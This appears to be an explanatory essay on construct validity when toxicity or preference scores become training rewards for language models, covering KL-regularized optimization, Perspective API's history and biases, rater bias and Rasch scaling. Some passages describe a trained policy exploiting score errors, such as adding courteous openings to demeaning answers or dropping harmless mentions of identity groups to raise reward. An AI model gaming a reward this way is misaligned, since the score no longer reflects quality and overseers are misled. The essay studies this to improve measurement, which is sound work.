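# Construct validity when a measurement label becomes a training objective

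## What happens to a measure when a model is trained on it

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of a property that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of traits such as anxiety and intelligence. It now matters for training language models because developers often take a score built to measure toxicity, helpfulness or honesty and use it as a reward, a number that training pushes the model to raise. The score may track the property well on the texts its makers checked it on. But training on the score changes the texts the model produces, and on the new texts the score may track the property badly, or track it well enough while some other problem appears.

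### From toxicity to a trained policy

Toxicity illustrates how a measure becomes a training objective. It is a construct, meaning a property that one wants to measure but cannot observe directly. Someone first writes a definition, such as "language that would insult or demean a reader". Raters apply the definition to comments, and their judgments are the labels. A developer then fits a classifier to the labels. For any text, the classifier returns a score, typically an estimate of how likely a rater would be to call the text toxic. The developer negates this score to turn it into a reward, then trains the language model (called the policy in reinforcement learning) to produce replies that earn more reward.

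Each step from the concept of toxicity to the training score loses part of the concept or adds something unrelated to it. The definition covers insults but may omit a calm argument that some group deserves its poverty. Raters hurry, disagree, or mistake a reclaimed slur for an attack. The classifier learns to reproduce their judgments partly from words that happened to appear in the texts they rated, including words unrelated to toxicity. The policy then trains on a single number that combines the effects of all these steps.

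Content moderators have scored comments for years and are familiar with the errors this produces. But people wrote most of those comments for their own reasons. Once the score becomes a reward, the scored texts come from a system whose output depends on the score.

### Validity belongs to an inference

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses cases where testers have no adequate standard to check a test against. An employer who has applicants manipulate blocks can validate the test by correlating scores with later job performance, but a clinician who wants to measure proneness to anxiety has no such outcome to use. A psychiatrist's rating is not an adequate standard because, like the test, it is based on a partial sample of the patient's behaviour.

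Their solution was to state the laws that connect the construct with observable things, derive predictions from those laws, and test them. They called the set of laws a nomological network. Their example is an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate .50 with how much a student's palms sweat when he hears that he has failed a psychology exam. Alone, this correlation supports only a prediction about sweating, since X might measure academic ambition rather than anxiety. If X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of the student's tenseness, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, the anxiety interpretation becomes more plausible relative to the ambition one. This process is never finished, and no single coefficient summarizes it.

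Validity applies to the inferences people draw from a test, not to the test itself. Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". The same test may be sound for some inferences and useless for others. People can use a toxicity classifier to infer at least that raters would object to a comment, that one forum is more toxic than another, that a policy which scores lower has become less toxic, and that lowering the score improves the policy. Agreement with raters on a sample of comments is decent evidence for the first inference but thin evidence for the last, which developers make when they use the classifier as a reward.

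Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, developed this view most fully. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) restates his 1989 definition of validity as an overall judgment of how far evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. Rewarding a model is one such action. Messick added that scores depend on the respondents and the context as well as the test items, so whether their meaning carries over to other people and settings is a continuing empirical question. That question arises when a policy under training replaces a forum's users as the respondent.

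Messick named two threats to construct validity. The first is construct underrepresentation, in which the assessment is too narrow to cover the whole construct. For example, a toxicity classifier might catch slurs but miss polite contempt. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, in which scores vary with something outside the construct. A classifier has this problem if it rates a comment as more toxic because it names a religious group or is written in African American English.

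Messick divided construct-irrelevant variance into two kinds. Irrelevant difficulty makes scores too low, as when a test of subject knowledge demands so much reading that poor readers fail it. Irrelevant easiness makes scores too high, as when the format of a question gives the answer away. Training on a reward moves a policy away from good text that the reward scores too low and toward bad text that it scores too high. These errors may roughly cancel in averaged forum statistics, but they do not cancel in training, because the policy can move away from the first kind of text and toward the second at the same time.

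Messick called the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". Skill in communicating mathematical ideas seems irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader construct that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Similarly, researchers need to define toxicity before they can call a classifier's response to identity terms an error.

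### The framework reaches machine learning

Computer scientists had mostly not assessed construct validity. They tested models on unseen data, so a toxicity classifier was judged by how well it predicted new labels from the same process that produced its training labels. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) argued that this habit hides the gap between a construct and its operationalization, the procedure used to measure it, and that many of the known harms of automated systems come from that gap.

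Their clearest case comes from American health care. Hospitals wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most from a programme of extra care, assumed these were the patients with the greatest needs, and measured need by predicted cost. But cost also reflects access to care. Black patients had cost less in the past than white patients with the same needs, so predicting cost more accurately would not have helped them. Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one such system, in which only 18% of the patients selected for the programme were Black.

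Jacobs and Wallach gathered seven aspects of construct validity from political science, education and psychology for testing an operationalization. Face validity means that the scores look plausible, and content validity means that the procedure covers the whole construct and nothing else. Scores have convergent validity if they agree with sound measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity if they don't track other constructs. They have predictive validity if they predict related facts that weren't used in the procedure, and hypothesis validity if they support what theory already holds about the construct. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the scores. Jacobs and Wallach also asked for reliability, which means that measuring the same thing twice should give about the same result. By contrast, one New York teacher with 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100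 one year and 96 the next.

That teacher's score came from a value-added model, which estimates how effective teachers are from changes in their pupils' test results. This is the example in Jacobs and Wallach closest to a reward. School districts used the scores to allocate resources and to decide who kept their job. Once the scores had become targets, some schools manipulated them, and teachers taught to the test.

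*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) extends the framework to language models that judge other models' answers. Like earlier work, it treats validity as a matter of degree that depends on context. Such a judge can supply training labels or the reward itself, so a policy trained on them can learn the judge's faults, just as it can learn a rater's.

### How training applies a score

In most preference training, the reward comes from a reward model, which a developer fits to human or machine judgments of which of two replies is better. The usual assumption, named after Bradley and Terry, is that a rater prefers one reply to another with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the first reply's reward minus the second's. If the rewards differ by 0.5, the rater would pick the higher-reward reply about 62% of the time. The negated score of a toxicity classifier can also serve as the reward, without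 any comparisons.

Reinforcement learning then has the policy write replies, scores them, and shifts probability toward the replies that scored well. Left to itself this process can carry the policy a long way from normal text. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a term that grows as the policy departs from its starting model, and they weight it with a number β. For a prompt x, with π for the policy, π_ref for the starting model and r(x,y) for the reward of reply y, training tries to maximize

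E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average E runs over the policy's own replies, and KL is the average, over those same replies, of log(π/π_ref). Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, build their analysis of reward errors on this objective and on its known solution:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)

If Z(x) is the constant that makes the right-hand side sum to one, the objective equals β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π. KL is never negative, and it is zero exactly when π equals π*.

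The best policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. For any two replies, the ratio of their probabilities changes by exp(d/β), where d is the difference in reward. Halving β squares that factor, and so does doubling every reward while β stays fixed. For this reason, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, two reward models can rank every pair of replies the same way and still produce different policies. Accuracy on ranked pairs, a common measure of reward model quality, does not capture this difference.

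Some methods skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization rearranges the solution above to express the reward as β·log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared, so the developer can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. The reward remains implicit in the policy, along with any bias in the labels.

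Best-of-n is a cruder method, in which the developer samples n replies from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. The model's weights don't change, but the score determines which replies users see, so this is an easy way to find out what the score selects for.

### An invented example: replies that mention a group

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a policy answers questions, and 20% of its non-toxic replies mention an identity group, such as Muslims or gay people. The mentions are harmless and often useful, but the toxicity score lowers the reward for each of these replies by 0.5. Otherwise, all non-toxic replies receive the same reward.

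At the start the odds of a mention are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. The optimum multiplies these odds by exp(−0.5/β).

| β | Factor on the odds | New odds | Share of non-toxic replies with a mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 1 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.152 | about 13% |
| 0.25 | 0.135 | 0.034 | 3.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.0067 | 0.0017 | 0.17% |

With a heavy penalty on movement the policy loses about a third of its mentions. With a light one it loses nearly all of them: one non-toxic reply in five becomes one in about six hundred. The classifier has not changed between the rows, only the pressure on it. (Real training runs do not reach the exact optimum, so the figures show where the pressure leads and not what a given run will yield.)

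A mild bias is enough to produce a deduction of 0.5: by the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would only have to choose the reply without the mention 62 times in 100 when two replies are equally good. In best-of-n selection, if all the candidates are non-toxic, a reply with a mention is selected only when every candidate has one. This happens in 0.2ⁿ of cases, or 4% for n = 2 and 0.16% for n = 4. A deduction of 0.01 would have the same effect, since only the order of the scores matters. In practice, replies differ in other ways that affect their scores, which would soften the result.

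An ordinary check would probably have missed the problem in this example. If toxic replies score 4 lower than non-toxic replies that contain no mention, and the classifier is tested on texts of which half are toxic, every non-toxic text outranks every toxic one, so ranking accuracy is perfect. The correlation between score and toxicity is about 0.997. The mentions account for only about 0.5% of the variance in scores, and most test developers would be pleased with so little construct-irrelevant variance.

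After training at β = 0.1, toxic replies have almost disappeared, along with nearly all the variance in score that toxicity accounted for. The remaining differences in score among the policy's replies come from mentions of groups. A developer who keeps training to reduce toxicity a little further is therefore training the policy almost entirely to avoid naming groups. Experiments on detoxification, which means making models produce less toxic text, have found broadly similar losses in real systems.

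### The texts one checks and the texts one gets

The audit distribution is the fixed set of texts on which somebody checks the score before training. The policy-induced distribution is the set of texts that the policy produces after training on the score. Lamparth and colleagues call the distance between them a measurement-versus-optimization gap, and they prove that scores from the audit distribution alone are not enough to establish that a correction to a biased reward has worked.

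Lamparth and colleagues also define how strongly a reward relies on a feature, such as length or confidence, in a way that Cronbach and Meehl would have recognized. They regress the reward on a list of features over a given distribution of texts and use the coefficients as the measure. They stress that the result depends on the list and the distribution as well as the reward, so the coefficients can change when the texts change, even if the reward model stays the same. The identity example is simpler because the deduction is 0.5 wherever it applies. If a classifier penalized mentions only in short replies, training that changed the length of replies would also change the average deduction for a mention.

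Two laws describe this kind of problem. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in the 1970s, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. He was thinking of relations between money and the rest of the economy that had held while the central bank only observed them. The psychologist Donald Campbell, writing about the evaluation of social programmes in the same decade, held that the more weight decision-makers put on a quantitative indicator, the more it attracts corruption and distorts the process it is meant to monitor. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase. It blurs Goodhart's point about a relation that fails with Campbell's point about people who have something to gain and the damage to the schools or police forces they work in.

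Strictly, neither law fits the table above. The penalty for mentioning a group is 0.5 both before and after training, so no regularity breaks down, and nobody corrupts anything. Training selects on an error the score already had, and changes only how often the policy writes texts the error affects. An auditor with the right suspicion could have found the error before training by comparing pairs of texts that differ only in whether they name a group.

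People's behaviour can also introduce measurement error. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of height, which a ruler measures with small errors that average out. Heights on dating websites are overstated, more so for men than for women, because taller profiles do better, and no study of rulers would have revealed that error. Cronbach and Meehl cite Gulliksen's similar point about coaching. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as their test score, the score still measures intellectual functioning, but if only the score rises, the test is a poor measure of it. Evaluating a trained policy likewise requires asking whether the construct improved along with the score.

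People who open a comment with thanks and good wishes seldom go on to abuse anyone, so a classifier trained on people's comments may treat courtesy as a sign of harmlessness, which it is in those comments. But if courteous openings raise a policy's reward during training, the policy will learn to add them to any answer, including demeaning ones. This is Goodhart's law in its proper sense, because the association between courtesy and goodwill depended on how people write and breaks down when the text comes from another source.

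A fixed classifier would always have given those courteous, demeaning texts good scores, so the error existed before training. An existing error and a new one look alike in the mathematics above, because the optimum only reweights replies that the starting model could already produce. But reweighting can make a very rare kind of reply dominant. Suppose the starting model writes some kind of reply once in a million times, and that this kind wrongly earns 2 extra points. At β = 1 it remains rare, at about seven in a million. At β = 0.1 the factor is exp(20), or roughly 485 million, and more than 99% of the policy's replies are of that kind. An audit of ten thousand texts from the starting model would probably not have contained one. For the person who has to make the decision, an error that no feasible audit could find is effectively new, and the way to find it is to optimize against the score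 and read the resulting texts.

### Do consequences count against validity?

Suppose a classifier does no harm when moderators use it to count toxic comments, but does harm once a policy is trained on it. Validity theorists disagree about whether the classifier is less valid than everyone thought.

Messick counted the effects of using a test, including unintended ones, as part of the evidence about what its scores mean. But he held that bad effects count against validity only if they stem from a source of invalidity, either construct underrepresentation or construct-irrelevant variance. If an accurate measure has unwelcome effects, the problem is one of social policy. Jacobs and Wallach argue more broadly that measurements should not be used in contexts where using them would compromise values we wish to uphold.

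Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The concept of validity* (2004), offered a much narrower account. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores, whatever the consequences of using the test. Borsboom and Wijsen (2016), in *Frankenstein’s validity monster*, later separated three questions. Whether a test measures what it should is a question of truth, whether we have good grounds for believing so is a question of evidence, and whether we ought to use the test is a question of ethics and politics. They argued that combining these into one verdict invites people to trade one against another, as if good intentions could make up for a poor instrument or a good instrument could excuse a bad decision.

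None of these authors discussed rewards for language models, but their positions extend easily to the identity example. On Messick's view, the disappearance of the mentions is evidence about the score. Because it results from construct-irrelevant variance, it counts against treating a lower score as a sign of a better policy, and so against the classifier's validity as a reward. The classifier may still be valid for counting toxic comments. On the view of Borsboom and colleagues, the classifier measures toxicity if toxicity causes its scores to vary, and in the example toxicity has a very large effect on them. The other influence on the scores is a flaw in precision or purity, so on this view the classifier still works as a measure, and the mistake was the decision to train on its scores.

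The two sides would agree about a different kind of harm. If the definition of toxicity includes slurs even when quoted, and the classifier detects them accurately, the trained policy may stop quoting a segregationist's speech to a history student. That is a loss for the student, but Messick would not call the score invalid, because it did what its definition required. Borsboom and Wijsen would not call it invalid either. Both sides would direct the complaint to whoever chose the definition or the use of the score.

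Messick's terms let someone who must approve a reward describe a common situation precisely, in which a score is valid for monitoring but has no established validity as a training objective. However, his view can lead people to think that enough validity evidence settles whether to train on the score, a mistake the stricter view guards against. On either view, a developer who has looked only at the audit distribution lacks evidence needed for the decision, whether it is called validity evidence or evidence about use.

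The first clause of the 2004 definition requires the attribute to exist. Temperature meets this requirement. Borsboom and Wijsen concede that most educational tests measure a mixture of knowledge from different fields rather than any single entity. Toxicity looks more like those tests than like temperature, because insult, threat, contempt and obscenity may share a label without sharing a cause. If so, the question of whether toxicity causes the score has no clear answer until somebody says which of them the word is supposed to cover.

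## Defining the construct and tracing how the labels were made

Someone who plans to reward a model for low toxicity has to define toxicity before asking whether a score measures it. A page is enough. This step is easy to skip because a borrowed classifier comes with its own definition. The page should answer four questions.

1. What does the construct include, and what does it leave out? Toxicity might include insults, threats and contempt for a group, and leave out swearing among friends, quoted slurs and unpopular opinions. Borderline examples with the intended verdicts settle more than a definition does.
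2. Whose judgment counts? The person addressed, the members of a group under discussion and a passing reader may all judge the same sentence differently.
3. In what context will the text appear? A sentence that is fine in an answer to a history student may be abusive in a message to a stranger.
4. What will people do with the score? A moderator who sorts comments by score still reads them and can overrule it. A training run has no such check.

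In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. The choice of raters is therefore not neutral, because it also sets the threshold for labeling a comment toxic.

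The next step is to trace every choice made between this statement of the construct and the label. These choices include where the texts came from, how the ones to label were selected, who the raters were, what they saw, what instructions they had, which answers they could give, and how their answers were combined. For a borrowed classifier, the trace also covers the output scale and the model version. Each entry should record the choice and how another reasonable choice would have affected the labels. An entry can be "unknown", but many unknowns are a reason not to train on the score.

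### Perspective API, from definition to score

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API in 2017 as a free service that scores short texts from 0 to 1 for toxicity and for attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". It lists feedback to commenters, help for moderators and filters for readers as uses for the score, but not rewarding a language model.

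The definition suits a newspaper's comment section but suits a chatbot less well, because the user is usually alone with it and has no wider discussion to leave. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) questions the definition even for social media. It cites an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there, so toxicity seems to keep some readers on the site as well as drive others away.

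*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), a Jigsaw paper, gives the same definition with "you" in place of "someone". This change matters because it lets a rater answer from her own reaction instead of predicting a stranger's. The instructions to raters differed more from the public definition, which requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive someone away. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the annotation scheme accepted either one. Raters could therefore apply the label to a blunt correction that readers welcomed, or to a polite opinion that drove them away.

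Dixon and colleagues trained their classifiers on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors argue about articles. Jigsaw later expanded the training data to 38 million records and the service to 18 languages, but Hartmann and colleagues found no adequate public account of who the raters were or how they worked. The service scored each text without information about the speaker, the target or the preceding conversation. It also scored only the first 501 characters, which the published documentation did not mention. If a developer had used it to reward page-long answers, the text after the opening sentences would not have affected the reward.

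The Perspective API site described the score as the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic. This likelihood is easy to mistake for severity, but a mild vulgarity that nearly everyone finds rude can score higher than a veiled threat that half of readers miss. A policy trained on the negated score learns to avoid text that readers easily recognize as toxic, which may not be the text that harms them most.

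Even when read as a probability, the score depends on how common toxic text is, because Jigsaw normalized it on a set that was half toxic and half not. Suppose a score of 0.9 is exactly right for such a set, so that the odds are 9 to 1. In a forum where 5% of comments are toxic, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 19, or a probability of about 32%. If a policy writes toxic text only 1% of the time, the probability is about 8%. As training makes toxic text rarer, a larger share of the remaining high scores are therefore false alarms, provided that the classifier scores toxic and non-toxic text as it did before.

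### Updates, dependence and closure

Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time and told users that it could not announce every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how this affected published results. In February 2023, they rescored the unchanged prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 web sentences that researchers use to test whether a language model continues a text in a toxic way. The original scores dated from before September 2020. With the same cut-off of 0.5, the number of prompts classed as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

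The shift was uneven, so it also changed how models ranked against each other. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark. The existing toxicity results were at most about six months old, but 13 models got new values for the share of toxic outputs. This caused 24 changes of rank, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. The researchers advise benchmark maintainers to keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. The same precaution would help a developer whose reward comes from someone else's server, since an update during a training run would change the objective without notice.

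Hartmann and colleagues examined 241 papers that used or studied the service. Setting aside 18 critiques, they sorted the other 223 by use.

| Use of Perspective API | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline for comparison with other classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discourse in social science | 50 |
| Filtering training data for language models | 29 |

In 140 of these papers, everything but the baselines, the score was the instrument that produced the finding or shaped the data. Hartmann and colleagues worry most about cases where one tool does several of these jobs. If it over-flags some group's speech, filtering removes that speech from the training data, and an evaluation with the same tool then counts the loss as an improvement. (Their evidence for this loop is a reading of the literature. They did not measure its size.)

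Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will end on 31 December 2026. It cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no help with migration. After that date, nobody can rescore an old output or test a new suspicion about the model. Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which remain available for comparison but can't be used to score new texts. The labels behind any replacement need to be traced too. Detoxify, the most common open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and so inherits Jigsaw's construct. Open-weight "guard" models take the definition from a prompt, so whoever writes the prompt chooses the construct.

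### Bias from the raters

A toxicity label can be biased because raters misjudge the texts. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) looked for this bias in two widely used sets of tweets. They estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. This estimate correlated 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one set of 25,000 tweets and 0.35 with "abusive" in the other, which had 100,000.

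Classifiers reproduced the pattern. The one that Sap and colleagues trained on the smaller set flagged 46% of the AAE tweets that raters had not called offensive, against 9% of the corresponding tweets in white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on AAE tweets, at 94.3% against 87.5%, because few AAE tweets in the test data carried a harmless label. The classifier got 46% of those harmless tweets wrong but only 5.7% of all AAE tweets, so the harmless ones were at most about 12% of the total. A developer who compared only accuracy across dialects would have concluded that the classifier favoured AAE speakers. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets, and all of them labelled AAE tweets abusive at substantially higher rates.

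These correlations do not show that raters are at fault. The tweets in the smaller set came from searches for terms in a hate speech database, so the AAE tweets among them may have been an unusual selection. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which separate groups of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated the same 1,351 tweets. Each group gave every tweet five ratings. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its likely dialect and was told to treat dialect as a proxy for the author's race. A third was told to consider the author's likely race.

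| What raters learned about an AAE tweet | "Could offend anyone": yes | "Offensive to you": yes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information lowered ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone. Only the instruction about race had a statistically significant effect on ratings of whether the tweet offended the rater personally. The table also shows why it matters to specify whose judgment counts. With no added information, changing the question from "you" to "anyone" raised the share of "yes" answers by nearly 16 percentage points.

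The experiment shows that the label depends on what raters know about the speaker, but it is weaker evidence that the lower figures are correct. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility Sap and colleagues raise. Judgments from AAE speakers would be better evidence if the construct gives their judgment priority, but recruiting by race alone may not be enough. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) linked rating AAE posts as racist to annotators' scores on a scale of racist beliefs, and found no effect of annotators' race.

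### Bias from the choice of texts

A classifier can learn a bias even when raters judge every comment correctly. Dixon and colleagues found that an early Jigsaw model gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. In the Wikipedia talk page data, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. About 9.6% of comments in their test set were toxic. If the same held for the training data, then roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, and a classifier with little else to go on would learn to associate the word with toxicity because people on those pages had used it mostly in attacks.

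To correct the imbalance, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the overrepresented identity terms harmlessly, enough to bring each term's share of toxic examples into line with the rest of the data. They balanced each range of comment length separately because toxic comments tended to be short. As a control, they trained another model with the same number of random passages added. A measure of how unevenly false alarms fell across identity terms dropped from 74.1 to 52.9 with the targeted passages and rose slightly, to 77.7, with the random ones. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. The improvement therefore came from balancing the data, not from adding more of it. However, much of the unevenness remained, and the method requires somebody to list the terms in advance.

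Tracing how the labels were made matters here because the two biases need different repairs. Adding more harmless passages would not have helped if raters had mislabelled AAE tweets, and giving raters better instructions would not have helped the Wikipedia classifier.

### Do annotators have a preference to report?

Raters who give preference labels may have had no view until somebody asked, a doubt that applies less strongly to toxicity labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, raise this objection to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training on such judgments. They build on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same survey question, asked months apart, were only weakly related.

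Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of answer. A non-attitude comes from a rater who has no view but answers because the task demands it. A constructed preference is assembled on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A measurement artifact comes from a flaw in the task or a lapse in the rater's attention. Only a genuine preference, which should be stable across occasions and wordings, fits what the training method assumes. Ghafouri and colleagues would drop or downweight non-attitudes, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, and repair the task where it causes artifacts.

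The evidence comes from two datasets in which people gave scores out of 100. In PRISM, one annotator saw the message "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and rated the exchange 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Across three pairs of equivalent PluriHarms prompts, 16.7% of repeat ratings differed by more than 30 points.

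It is unclear how common each type of answer is. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of 44 repeated PRISM ratings (57%) as non-attitudes, but they had chosen those 44 because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the figure is weak evidence about annotations in general. Scores out of 100 are also harder to repeat than a choice between two replies. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality rest on stable preferences.

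One could argue that noise in individual answers is acceptable if there are many of them. Suppose that 40% of answers are coin flips and the rest favour the better reply 80% of the time. The better reply then wins 68% of comparisons. A thousand answers would be enough to estimate that figure to within about three percentage points and distinguish it from an even split. Few pairs get a thousand answers, but a reward model pools the evidence from many similar pairs. In the Bradley–Terry model, the coin flips shrink the reward difference from 1.39 to 0.75, and a smaller β compensates if the noise is the same everywhere.

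That defence needs two assumptions. One is that noise is spread evenly. If coin flips make up 10% of answers about code and 60% of answers about politics, the same underlying preference yields reward differences of 1.21 and 0.49, and training pushes about two and a half times as hard on code. The other is that people without a view choose at random. Suppose instead that they pick the longer reply 70% of the time. Between equally good replies the longer one now wins 58% of comparisons, which gives length a reward of 0.32. At β = 0.1 the optimum multiplies the odds of the longer reply by about 25. Collecting more answers only estimates the 0.32 more precisely. (A habit of picking whichever reply comes first is less dangerous, because a developer can randomize the order and cancel it.)

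Ghafouri and colleagues concede that someone who prefers a reply in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. As evidence that inconsistency is not purely random, they report that the more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. Removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

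This shows that the noise is skewed in one direction, but not which verdicts were right. An annotator who gives almost everything 100 is highly consistent, so part of the link between consistency and severity may arise because scores at the top of the scale have no room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering improves the resulting reward model. Until that is settled, repeating a small share of items and offering a "no preference" answer seems safer than discarding annotators, because both show where the labels are weak while keeping everyone's answers.

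### Separating the comment from the rater

Educational testing has a long-standing way to deal with strict and lenient examiners. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, applied it to hate speech. They began with a written construct: a scale of eight levels that runs from support for genocide through dehumanization, hostility and bias to neutral, supportive and finally counter-speech. They then replaced the single question "is this hate speech?" with ten narrower items, among them whether a comment is respectful, insults a group, dehumanizes it or calls for violence against it. (They kept the yes-or-no question as the tenth.)

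The faceted Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, places comments, items and raters on one scale:

log(p_nijk / p_nij(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

Here p_nijk is the probability that rater j gives comment n the answer k on item i, and p_nij(k−1) is the probability of the next milder answer. θ_n is the hatefulness of the comment, and δ_i is the difficulty of the item. The estimated difficulty was 3.11 for calls for genocide and −2.26 for disrespect, since a comment has to be far more hateful before raters see a call for genocide in it. α_j is the severity of the rater, and τ_k is the extra difficulty of moving from answer k−1 to answer k. A rater with a high α is less likely to call a comment hateful, just as a severe examiner is less likely to give high marks.

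In an invented example, "does this comment dehumanize the group?" becomes a yes-or-no question, with τ set to zero and the difficulty kept at the 0.61 that Kennedy and colleagues estimated. Ann has α = −1 and is quick to see hate, while Bob has α = +1. Comment X has θ = 0.61, and comment Y, which is more hateful, has θ = 1.61. For Ann and comment X, the log-odds of a "yes" are 0.61 − 0.61 + 1 = 1, a probability of 73%.

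| | Ann (α = −1) | Bob (α = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Comment X (θ = 0.61) | 73% | 27% |
| Comment Y (θ = 1.61) | 88% | 50% |

If only Ann rates X and only Bob rates Y, the raw answers make X look worse, with a 73% chance of a "yes" against 50% for Y. The model corrects for this by adding the item's difficulty and the rater's severity back to the log-odds of a "yes". X then scores 1 + 0.61 − 1 = 0.61 and Y scores 0 + 0.61 + 1 = 1.61, which correctly ranks Y as worse. On the item about calls for violence, which has a difficulty of 2.22, the chance of a "yes" for X drops to 35% with Ann and 7% with Bob, but Ann's odds are still about 7.4 times Bob's. This ratio is the same for every comment and item, so comments that both have rated show how much their severity differs.

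So the raters have to overlap. Kennedy and colleagues gave each rater 20 new comments and 6 from a shared reference set, and had four people rate each new comment, which linked all the raters in one network. They started with 11,143 raters and excluded nearly a third, partly for answers that were much more erratic, or much more uniform, than the model predicted. They used the remaining answers to place 50,000 comments on the scale. An attribute's name is a poor guide to what it measures. Perspective's identity attack score has the name closest to hate speech, but its correlation with the scale was only 0.42, compared with 0.66 for the general toxicity score.

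Kennedy and colleagues call their measure "debiased", which claims too much. The model gives each rater one severity for all comments, so it removes only a general tendency to be harsh or lenient. Suppose Ann and Bob both read AAE as more hateful than it is, by one point on the scale. Their severities stay at −1 and +1, and the model adds the extra point to θ for every AAE comment. Kennedy and colleagues note that tests of differential item functioning could find a dialect bias in particular items, but they left those tests to future work. Such tests check whether raters answer an item differently for some group of comments at the same overall level. They would miss a bias that affected all ten items equally, which only outside evidence about the comments could reveal.

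### Why agreement does not establish validity

Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability, meaning that another panel recruited and instructed in the same way would probably produce similar labels. Validity is whether those labels capture the construct. In the example above, Ann and Bob could agree completely about how AAE comments rank against others and both be wrong. The workers in the experiment by Sap and colleagues agreed about 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend anyone, yet a sentence about dialect changed their answers.

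In classical test theory, a score's correlation with its construct cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 0.94 for their comment scores, so the maximum correlation is about 0.97. But even a perfectly reliable score can have zero correlation with the construct. Agreement with an existing benchmark is no better as evidence of validity, because most toxicity benchmarks take their labels from the annotation scheme behind Perspective API, as Hartmann and colleagues point out.

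Two raters can disagree without either being wrong. In the Rasch model, raters with different severities should give different answers to the same comment, and each needs only to be consistent. Other disagreements arise because a comment would affect people differently, as in the survey by Kumar and colleagues. A developer who keeps only the texts on which raters agree will get a higher reliability figure but a narrower construct, because veiled threats and reclaimed slurs will be the first texts removed. If a policy later writes such texts, its rewards will be based on labels for easier cases.

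## Testing what a score responds to before training on it

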